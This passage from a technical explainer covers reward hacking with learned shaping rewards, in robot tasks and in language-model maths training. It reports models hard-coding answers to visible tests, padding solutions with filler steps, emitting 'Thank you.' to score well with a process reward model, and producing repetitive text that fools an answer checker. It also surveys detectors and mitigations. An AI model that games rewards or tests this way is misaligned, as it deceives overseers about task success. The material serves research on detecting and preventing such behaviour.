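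The exponential tilt can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can create new ones. To test the size of the tilt's predictions, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 drawer attempts until their mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. Both predictions had the right direction, but the one for failures was too low, even though the reweighting used the reward gain measured after training.

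In the restricted setting with 24 noise patterns, where the policy had little room for new behaviour, the predictions followed the measured changes more closely, with rank correlations of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. These predictions also relied on the measured reward gain, so a developer can't use them to predict the size of an increase in advance.

A developer also has to name the relevant type of failure before sorting the attempts. If the robot had another trick that the labels didn't distinguish, it would be hidden among the other failures, just as wrong-object failures were hidden in the overall AUROC. Watching the highest-scoring failures first could help find such cases. But a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 512.

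A developer can know that a failure will grow without knowing how soon it will dominate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems. The tests had loopholes, and an answer that exploited one could earn as much as a correct solution. The rule would flag such answers under any training settings, but the point at which half of all answers used the loophole varied widely. Models that exploited it more often at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. Sampling more answers per problem and training on easy problems first both tended to make that point come sooner.

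In one of the two loopholes, hard-coding the answers to the visible tests was at first much rarer than submitting ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass them, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict when exploitation would take over in a larger one. The simulator's median prediction was off by an average of 11.3 per cent across eight new training set-ups, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five actual runs of each set-up.

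## Keeping the signal in bounds during training

Tests on the starting policy can miss a failure, and they can't show when a known failure will become common. Developers therefore have to keep measuring the agent's behaviour during training, and they need ways to correct the learned reward or limit its influence when that behaviour looks wrong.

### What to record

A developer can't detect the learned reward's errors from the reward itself, and so needs other records. The most important is the task outcome, measured at regular intervals on a fixed set of test scenarios. The measurement can come from a sensor, the simulator's internal state or a person watching videos, but not from the reward model, because its false positives would count as successes. The developer should also count how many attempts end in each named type of failure, such as opening the wrong drawer. The last record needed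 is a control run with the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of experience, in which the agent trains on the task reward alone.

Suppose a robot learns to open one of two drawers with the help of a learned shaping reward. The table gives invented results for 200 test attempts before training, after a control run, and after training with three different faults.

| Measure | Before | Control | Noise | Stagnation | Exploitation |
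|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average learned reward | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Right drawer opened | 10% | 30% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 8% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| Still waiting at the handle at the end | 12% | 8% | 12% | 80% | 10% |

With a noisy reward, the learned reward and the success rate both rise slowly, and the other two counts don't change. With stagnation, the learned reward is high because the robot waits in a good position, and both drawers stay shut. With exploitation, the robot opens the right drawer about as often as with noise, so the count of wrong drawers distinguishes the two faults where the success rate alone would not. The control run shows that the task didn't cause the increase.

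Small changes in these counts may be due to chance. With 200 attempts, wrong-drawer failures could easily rise from 8 to 12 per cent by chance, but a rise to 35 per cent is unlikely to have happened that way. Results also vary between training runs, so *CriticHack* used three to five runs for each reward in its main comparison. A control run roughly doubles the amount of training needed, so a developer working with a physical robot may only be able to do a short one.

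### Automatic alarms

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to automate this monitoring with six detectors. One compares the ratio of training reward to true reward with its usual value. Another raises an alarm if the correlation between the two rewards, measured over 50 steps, drops by more than 0.5. The others check for signs such as unusual action sequences or sudden jumps in reward.

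Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found exploitation in 21.3 per cent of them. The detectors caught 81.7 per cent of these cases, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms falls when exploitation is rarer. The published figures imply that about 6 per cent of episodes without exploitation set off an alarm, so if only 2 per cent of episodes involved exploitation, as might happen early in training, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

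A sparse task reward causes a bigger problem. The true reward is 0 throughout a failed attempt, so the ratio is undefined. The correlation is also undefined, because the true reward doesn't vary. These are the two detectors whose removal hurt the results most, but they don't work as described on the tasks where shaping is most useful.

The study is a useful list of things to measure, but its percentages are weak evidence, partly because its numbers are hard to reconcile. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds would make 750 training runs, so the 15,247 episodes analysed would average about 20 per run. Yet Shihab and colleagues report that exploitation typically appears between episodes 200 and 800. They also give 2,156 as both the number of all labelled episodes and the number of harmless ones used to train a rival detector. Their best combination of remedies reduced exploitation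 by 54.6 per cent and performance by 9.1 per cent, and they expect worse results outside controlled tests.

### Refreshing the reward model

When a developer finds an agent exploiting the reward model, the most direct remedy is to label examples of the exploitation and refit the model. The endless rallies in Pong showed that labels from the start of training aren't enough, because the agent reaches new states as its policy changes.

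Christiano and colleagues collected most of their labels during training, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. The reward model received about as many labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 2 million and 4 million. This schedule gives the model a good start and lets it keep learning as the agent's behaviour changes.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens without new labels. Their agents first imitated expert play in nine Atari games and then trained on a preference-based reward model, which the researchers refitted as training went on. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

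Training a new agent with a finished, frozen reward model did not lead to significantly better play in any game than training with a model that was still learning, and it led to much worse play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. Careless labelling can't explain the result, because in most of these experiments a program labelled the clips according to the true score. The model had never received labels for the behaviour that the new agent discovered.

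Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With fresh labels, the true score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the true score later recovered. Some delay is unavoidable when a system picks clips at random, because the reward model gets most of its evidence against a trick after the agent has started to use it regularly. If 1 per cent of clips show a new trick, 100 pairs of clips contain about two examples of it, compared with about 40 once 20 per cent of clips show it.

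The full schedule had 6,800 labels per game, which would take a person about six to nine hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured. Fresh labels also help only if the labellers judge the behaviour correctly. Human labels led to clearly worse play than the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, which created "reward pits" where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

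Refitting also changes the reward that the agent is learning to maximise. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward, and had to adjust how much one of them explored. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved. If the shaping reward is potential-based, the program also has to handle each change of potential consistently.

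### When a finished reward model fails a new agent

The Atari result raises the question of what a reward model has learned if it works for one agent but fails for the next. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. One agent, the sampler, trained alongside the reward model and supplied the clips for comparison. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents, called relearners. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners per run.

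McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler, the agent trained alongside the reward model, trained between rounds of labelling. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. More training improved the sampler but led to worse performance in the relearners, which are new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward model. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learned to distinguish good running from very good running, but not how to guide a robot that can't run yet. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the effect didn't appear in a much simpler environment.

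*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem. It uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function and then trains new policies on the result. These policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper therefore recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

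This matters mainly to people who plan to reuse the reward model, whether for a new robot, a better algorithm or a training run restarted from scratch, rather than discard it after getting the first policy. They should keep the early comparisons, which show clumsy behaviour, and test the frozen model on several new agents before relying on it.

### Averaging several reward models

McKinney and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, prevented these failures in one small environment. The environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The sampler rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other one. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With the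 average of five models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The experiment used 20 random seeds.

An agent looks for the highest score, and with enough unfamiliar states, a learned reward model will probably give one of them a very high score by accident. Suppose the states inside a room have a reward of 2, and 1,000 unfamiliar states outside it have a true reward of 0. If the model's errors on the unfamiliar states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest false score will be about 3.2 on average, and the agent will leave the room to collect it. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to about 1.4, so the agent stays inside.

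Now suppose the five models share part of their error, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them. The highest false score is then about 2.5, and the agent leaves again. Adding more models hardly helps, because the shared error doesn't average out. Even with an unlimited number of models, the highest false score would be about 2.3.

A developer can also subtract a penalty for disagreement:

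r = mean − k × standard deviation,

where k sets how cautious the reward is. If three models score a state at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.57. With k = 1 the reward is 0.33, so a familiar state that all three score at 0.8 is now more attractive. This is the opposite of RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus for disagreement so that it explores. A penalty can therefore keep the agent away from the unfamiliar states it has to pass through to reach the goal.

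The penalty also doesn't correct errors that all the models share. If all three give a wrong-drawer attempt 0.9, the standard deviation is 0 and the reward stays at 0.9. Models are likely to share errors if they learned from the same labels or use the same pretrained encoder, but even separately developed models can share them. In *CriticHack*, both Robometer and RoboReward scored wrong-drawer attempts above the average attempt. Averaging their scores would give about 0.78 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.56 for all attempts, so an ensemble of the two would still fail the pre-training check.

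Averaging reward models takes little compute when they are small networks, and Christiano and colleagues used three by default. It takes much more when each one is a vision-language model with billions of parameters. Disagreement between the models also isn't a reliable guide to what needs labelling. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed the updates.

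### A floor under task performance

Refreshing and averaging both try to make the learned reward more accurate. A different approach accepts that it has errors and increases the weight of the task reward whenever the agent falls behind on the task. Let J(π) be the average task return of a policy π, and H(π) its average return from the shaping reward. The agent solves

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_ref),

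where π_ref is a reference policy that sets the floor.

To turn this into an ordinary training problem, we add a multiplier α, which can't be negative:

min over α, max over π: J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_ref)].

For a given α, the agent's choices don't affect J(π_ref), so this amounts to training on (1 + α)R + F at every step. After each round, the program updates the multiplier:

α ← α − η[J(π) − J(π_ref)],

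where η is a step size. Suppose α is 1, η is 0.5, and the agent succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts while the reference succeeds in 50 per cent. The multiplier rises to 1.1, so the task reward counts 2.1 times as much as the shaping reward instead of twice as much. If the agent later overtakes the reference, the multiplier falls again.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced EIPO, a method of this kind for novelty bonuses. Its reference policy trains on the task reward alone, so the agent has to do at least as well as it would have without the bonus. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) introduced HEPO, whose reference policy trains only on the shaping reward. The main policy and the reference each collect half the attempts and learn from all of them, so the reference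 requires no extra experience.

The comparison used 29 simulated robot tasks with hand-written shaping rewards and five training runs each. HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating a policy trained only on the shaping reward. EIPO, potential-based shaping and a fixed sum of the task and shaping rewards did not improve on that policy.

The second experiment more closely resembles training with a flawed learned reward. Twelve graduate students with varying experience wrote shaping rewards for a robot that opens a cabinet. Two got a sign wrong and rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet. Training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94, where 1 is the result with the benchmark's own carefully designed reward. HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve rewards.

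Potential-based shaping scored 0 here. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the guarantee concerns which policy is best, not how fast an agent finds it, so slow learning doesn't contradict it. They also used each hand-written reward directly as the potential, and such a reward can include terms that are poor indicators of how promising a state is, like a penalty for large movements. Potential-based shaping sped up learning in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, where the potential came from a model that ranked states by progress.

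A reference policy that trains only on a bad learned reward may never complete the task, in which case the floor is 0 and every policy meets it. EIPO's reference gives a more meaningful guarantee, but it may also fail on hard tasks. HEPO performed notably worse when Lee and colleagues gave it this reference.

Neither floor helps much before the first successes. In the earlier drawer-task calculation, wrong-drawer failures do not initially increase if α is above about 0.7. If the robot started with a success rate of 1 per cent, α would have to exceed about 28. With a gap of one percentage point between the two policies and η = 0.5, each update adds 0.005 to α, so reaching that value would take more than 5,000 updates.

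A floor on success can also miss exploitation that increases as success improves. In the drawer experiments, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17 to about 27 per cent while wrong-drawer failures increased. A floor set at the starting policy's success rate would never have raised the multiplier. The control runs reached about 31 per cent, so a floor set by a policy trained on the task reward would have raised it, but noise could hide a gap this small. With 50 attempts per policy and success rates near 30 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points.

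HEPO is not proven to converge to the best policy, and it has to keep two policies in memory, which Lee and colleagues see as an obstacle to using it with large language models. All their main tests used hand-written rewards, so any claim about how it performs with learned rewards is still an extrapolation.

### Penalising named failures

If success and a failure can both increase during training, the developer can constrain the failure directly. Osei (2026) tries this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid. The robot is supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but it receives reward for every square that doesn't look dirty to a sensor. It can therefore earn reward by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it.

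The remedy is a penalty of 2 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Adding the penalty reduced the number of times the trained robot covered dirt from two to zero, and raised the number of pieces it delivered from zero to two out of four.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because only the penalised robot learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. This suggests that the demonstrations accounted for much of the improvement.

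Osei also proves that in this grid the sensor's total gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. If those events were strictly limited to K, the gain could exceed deliveries by at most K. The proof assumes that each piece of dirt has exactly one outcome. The reported results do not fit the proof well. The penalised robot has one penalised event and no covered dirt, so it must have ended the episode carrying a piece, but Osei reports that it abandoned none. Both robots also finish with the same sensor score on the same grid, yet Osei reports their gains as 2 and 3.

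The idea is still reasonable when a program can reliably recognise a particular failure. But it covers only the failures on the list, and a crude rule can also block the task. *CriticHack*'s rule against moving any unnamed object by more than a millimetre made the robot succeed much less often, because even good attempts disturbed the other drawer.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

A developer who can't list the failures can instead assume that the true reward lies somewhere within a certain distance of the learned one. Reward-robust training looks for the policy with the best return under the worst reward in that set:

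maximise over π the minimum over r in U of J(π, r),

where U is the set of plausible rewards and J(π, r) is the average return of policy π under reward r.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that much of this search is wasted, because many rewards in U differ only by a potential-based term and so rank all policies in the same order. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards affects which action is better, so raising both by 0.2 leaves the policy's problem unchanged.

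Their method keeps one representative from each group of equivalent rewards. They prove that this leaves the worst-case return unchanged when the starting state's potential is set to 0. In their experiments, the method reached higher returns than other robust methods and lost less when the reward was perturbed.

This makes robust training more efficient, but it doesn't help the developer choose U. If the true reward gives the wrong drawer 0 and the learned reward gives it 0.6, a set that allows errors of up to 0.1 per state doesn't include the true reward. A set large enough to include it would also contain rewards that give the right drawer no value, and the policy might become too cautious to learn the task. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy is a form of robust training for one choice of U. In the drawer experiments, a stronger KL penalty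 would only have slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

### An order for trying the remedies

The developer should use the measurements to decide what to try first. If the agent stagnates, the developer should check how the score enters the reward before collecting any labels. Little more than a change to the program is needed to switch to a correct potential-based form, limit how much learned reward the agent can earn in one attempt, or fade the guidance to nothing, as in PIES. If the reward is noisy but success keeps rising, longer training may be enough. Averaging a few small reward models takes little extra computation.

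Refreshing the reward model is the best-supported remedy for exploitation, because the Atari experiments directly compared frozen and refreshed models in nine games. The developer should watch the highest-scoring failures, label examples of them and refit the model to the old and new labels. Before training continues, they can repeat the pre-training check on the current policy's attempts. If the failures still score above the average attempt, the model needs more examples or a different design, and an ensemble of similar models probably won't help.

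A floor on task performance makes sense once the agent succeeds often enough for the program to measure the gap to the reference. Until then, the developer can penalise a specific failure, provided that a program can detect it without also punishing good attempts. The developer should keep counting other failures in case the agent shifts to a new one. Robust training is the last option to try, because it needs a good estimate of the size of the reward model's errors, and a developer with that estimate can often correct the errors directly.

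If the agent still does worse than the control run, the learned reward is hurting performance overall. The developer can then remove it and continue training on the task reward alone, starting from the saved policy with the best measured task outcomes. That policy may be much older than the one with the highest learned reward.

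## Step-level learned rewards in language-model training

Developers also use learned shaping rewards to train language models. For example, a model works through a maths problem in several steps, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. This task reward doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned reward function that scores each step, so adding its scores to the task reward is a form of reward shaping.

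### A solution as an episode

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is always the old state with the new token added, so the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1, because every solution ends.

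The text only gets longer, so the model can't circle back to an earlier state like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. But it can keep adding steps, and it chooses when to stop. Each state contains all the text so far, so a score for that text is a function of the state, as the invariance theorem requires of a potential.

Having people label the steps that a PRM learns from is expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled them automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a language model continue the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. If each continuation has a 30 per cent chance of success, the step will be labelled correct 94 per cent of the time. A pointless step after sound reasoning hardly changes the chance of success, so it will usually be labelled correct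 too. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites further evidence that PRMs often rely on shallow signs of consistency rather than the logic of the argument.

### When every extra step pays

Gao and colleagues trained small language models on maths problems, using the task reward plus the sum of the step scores. A right answer was worth 5 and each step at most 1. The models learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing to the solution. In one example, a model asked for the tenth term of a number sequence wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It then wrote single words and an emoji, which still scored 0.12 to 0.20, and the total return reached 146.

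Two example solutions to the same problem help compare possible corrections. A correct answer earns 1. The short solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and its answer is correct. The padded solution has the same first two scores, followed by eight filler steps that score 0.7 each, and its answer is wrong. The total is 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 for the short solution and 7.3 for the padded one.

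Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

r = min(score − η, 0).

A good step then gets zero reward and a poor one gets a negative reward, so extra steps can't raise the total. With η = 0.8, each filler step lowers the total by 0.1. Filler that scored 0.8 or more would go unpenalised, so the threshold has to be chosen for the particular PRM.

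Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. In the short solution, the four rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0. They sum to 0.9, the first step's score, because the second and third scores cancel.

| Rule | Short solution, right answer | Padded solution, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1 | 0 |
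| Sum of step scores | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Delta | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but a different term remains after the scores cancel. Under Delta, the return from any step except the last is that step's score plus the task reward, so the score still influences which step the model learns to write. Under potential-based shaping, the return would be the task reward minus the score of the text before that step. The model can no longer change that text, so the scores wouldn't favour one next step over another. If the algorithm learns only from complete returns, the potential can make the updates less noisy but can't change their average direction.

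Delta provides guidance but loses the guarantee, though the weights limit the damage. With scores between 0 and 1 and a right answer worth 5, every right solution earns at least 5 and every wrong one at most 1. A model that can't yet solve the problem reliably may still accept a lower chance of success for a higher-scoring step, because raising a step's score from 0.4 to 0.9 is worth as much as raising the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points.

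The table shows MATH benchmark results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. In the first column of results, the model always chose the most probable next token, and in the second it sampled each token according to its predicted probabilities.

| Training reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Task reward alone | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Task reward + sum of step scores (after one epoch) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
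| Task reward + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Task reward + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Task reward + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Summing the rewards without correction left the model worse than before training, even though the task reward was always included. The corrections removed this harm but added little to what the task reward achieved alone. Across six models, using Clip and Delta together changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the task reward alone when the model always chose the most probable token. Confirming differences this small requires repeated training runs. The gains when tokens were sampled were mostly larger, between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

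Gao and colleagues also tried a learned estimate of whether the whole solution was correct. Adding this estimate to the task reward made almost no difference, probably because the checker already provided the same information more accurately.

### Crediting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to summing the step rewards. When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one wrong step can ruin an argument. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule for training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get 0.

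In practice, they multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight,

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then add up the results as usual. The sum in the denominator runs over all the steps, and a small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the short solution gets 0.85 from its step scores and the padded one 0.71. These are close to the exact minimums, 0.8 and 0.7, and neither can grow without limit as the solution gets longer.

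Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model fitted to human labels. When they summed the reward model's scores over the steps of a solution, training collapsed at training step 25. The model learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it, because introductory remarks scored well and attempts at a solution risked low scores. By training step 80, its average over five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent.

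With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The model reached 49.3 per cent when trained on the PRM's scores alone and 48.3 per cent when trained on the task reward alone. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

Using the minimum only delayed exploitation, however. At training step 270 in the run without a task reward, the PRM's score rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can give a high score to a harmless opening even if nothing follows. The minimum also favours stopping early, because another step can lower it but never raise it. If "Thank you." scores 0.95, it beats the short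 solution's 0.8 unless right answers earn a separate reward.

Cheng and colleagues therefore supplied the known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, and the task reward applied only to those. This kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 per cent. Most of the lead over the other two versions comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where this version scored 82.5 per cent and the others scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions average between 45 and 46 per cent. Combining the rewards also gave the best results with two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points. All these figures come from each model's best checkpoint, so they don't include any later collapse.

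The answer checker can fail as well. In a run with doubled step rewards, the checker accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions because they contained the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to give repetitive solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

### Subtracting the average score

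All these rules leave some of the PRM's score in the total. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods that aim to keep the best policy unchanged. The first, generalised reward matching (GRM), subtracts the average step score of a solution from each of its scores:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄.

In the padded solution, the average is 0.73. The first two steps now earn 0.17 and 0.07, and each of the eight filler steps earns −0.03. These rewards add up to 0, as they do for solutions of any length, so the short solution's total is 1 and the padded one's is 0.

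The second method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the step rewards only where they would affect which solutions are best. It compares each solution's total reward with the highest total among correct solutions to the same problem. If a wrong solution would earn at least that much, ADOPS lowers its total to just below it. If a correct solution would earn less, ADOPS raises its total to match. Suppose the short solution has the highest total among correct solutions, at 4.5. The padded solution's total then falls from 7.3 to just under 4.5, and the total for a correct solution whose step rewards add up to only 2.6 rises from 3.6 to 4.5.

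Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 problems. Each step is labelled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each problem, they found the solutions with the highest sum of step labels and task reward. A wrong solution with the highest sum counts as a false positive, and a right solution with a lower sum counts as a false negative. The table gives each group as a share of all solutions.

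| Group | Original reward | Delta | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, highest total | 7.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Right answer, lower total (false negative) | 44.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answer, highest total (false positive) | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answer, lower total | 44.6% | 34.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

The original reward's false-negative rate of 44.8 per cent also counts right solutions that earned less than another right solution, for instance one with more good steps, so it doesn't measure how often wrong solutions beat right ones. About 30 per cent of the solutions with the highest totals had a wrong answer, which is a clearer measure of the incentive to be wrong.

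Delta has more false positives than the original reward, but this test was less favourable to Delta than its intended use. With labels of −1 and 1 and a right answer worth 1, a wrong solution with a good first step earns 1, while a right solution with a poor first step earns 0. The weights Gao and colleagues use rule out this reversal. Some problems may also have no right solution in the dataset, so a wrong solution could have the highest total without displacing a right one. That would help explain why Delta has 13.5 per cent false positives but only 0.6 per cent false negatives.

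The zeros for GRM follow from the algebra, because its totals always equal the task reward. The analysis therefore shows that the original reward creates bad incentives and that the corrected totals remove them. Forbes and colleagues didn't train a model, so the analysis doesn't show whether either correction would help a model learn faster or reach higher accuracy.

How GRM affects training depends on the algorithm. If the algorithm uses only each solution's total reward, as the usual form of GRPO does, subtracting the average completely removes the PRM's influence on training.

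Other algorithms credit each step with only the rewards that come after it, so the zero total isn't enough to stop them from favouring filler. Suppose a model has written ten steps with an average score of 0.5. If it adds one more step that scores 0.5 and gives a right answer, the step earns 0 and the answer earns 1. If it instead adds ten filler steps that score 1 and gives a wrong answer, the average rises to 0.75, so each filler step earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, or 2.5 in all. The first ten steps now earn −2.5 between them, which brings the total to 0, but these algorithms would still favour the filler because the later rewards add up to 2.5 instead of 1.

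ADOPS keeps more of the PRM's guidance, but the gap between the scores of right and wrong solutions can become tiny. If a wrong solution scores 4.49 and a right one scores 4.5, random variation in training could easily hide the difference.

An earlier experiment suggests that preserving the best policy can remove useful guidance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested older versions of both methods with a novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. GRM and PIES preserved the best policy in theory, but neither did better than the plain novelty bonus. The paper's own method, ADOPS, did better than the plain bonus, using the agent's value estimates to decide when to correct it. These results come from exploration in a game and may not carry over to step scores in maths.

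### Extra reward only for right answers

A simpler safeguard is to give the extra reward only when the answer is right. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this safeguard in DIVER, a method that rewards a model for finding different ways to solve a problem. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and DIVER scores each one by how little its wording overlaps with the others, or by the share of its formulas that appear in none of the others. These scores come from fixed calculations, but the safeguard would work equally well for a PRM.

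Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based, with the diversity of the text so far as the potential. But their sum doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end, so the total still includes the diversity of the finished solution. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In practice, they limit its effect by capping it, lowering its weight λ during training, and giving it only to right answers.

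In an ablation, Hu and colleagues rewarded diversity either in all solutions or only in wrong ones. In both cases, the solutions became extremely long and accuracy dropped severely. A length penalty stopped solutions from growing longer, but accuracy remained poor. With the bonus restricted to right answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged up to 43.1 per cent on maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent for a GRPO baseline and 41.8 per cent for the best of the other exploration methods.

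The restriction ensures that no wrong solution earns more than a right one, but the model can still trade some accuracy for diversity. If the bonus is at most 0.1, an approach that is right 90 per cent of the time and earns the full bonus for every right answer averages a reward of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time but earns no bonus. The restriction also prevents the bonus from helping a model find its first right answer, because eight wrong solutions all earn 0.

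If all eight solutions in a group are right, GRPO's rescaling means that λ has almost no effect. For example, in a group of two right solutions that earn 1.02 and 1.04, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into −1 and +1, the same values that a wrong and a right solution would get. Reducing λ to a tenth of its value gives 1.002 and 1.004, which also become −1 and +1. Lowering λ therefore limits the bonus mainly in groups that contain both right and wrong solutions.

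*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that similarly makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program.

### Shaping as a transformation of the reward

Many language-model tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no correct answer to check against. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model usually trains on a preference model's score alone, so the learned reward replaces the task reward. Researchers in this area often use "reward shaping" to mean transforming that score before training on it, without adding another reward to it.

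Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transformation called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the reply's score r with the score r_ref of a reply by the starting model:

r_RL = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

PAR's reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preference model would favour the new reply over a reference reply. By default, PAR averages this value over ten reference replies, though one worked about as well. If the new reply scores the same as the reference, the reward is 0.5. If it scores 2 points higher, the reward is 0.88; 6 points higher gives 0.9975, and 10 gives 0.99995. Early improvements therefore raise the reward much more than later ones.

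PAR doesn't change which of two replies to the same prompt scores higher, so it can't correct a false positive. It only reduces how much extra reward the model gets for raising an already high score. Fu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005. At that weight, the ideal policy given by the exponential-tilt formula would favour a reply with a lead of 10 over one with a lead of 6 by a factor of only about 1.6. With the raw scores, the factor would be e⁸⁰⁰, so even a small error among the highest scores could dominate training.

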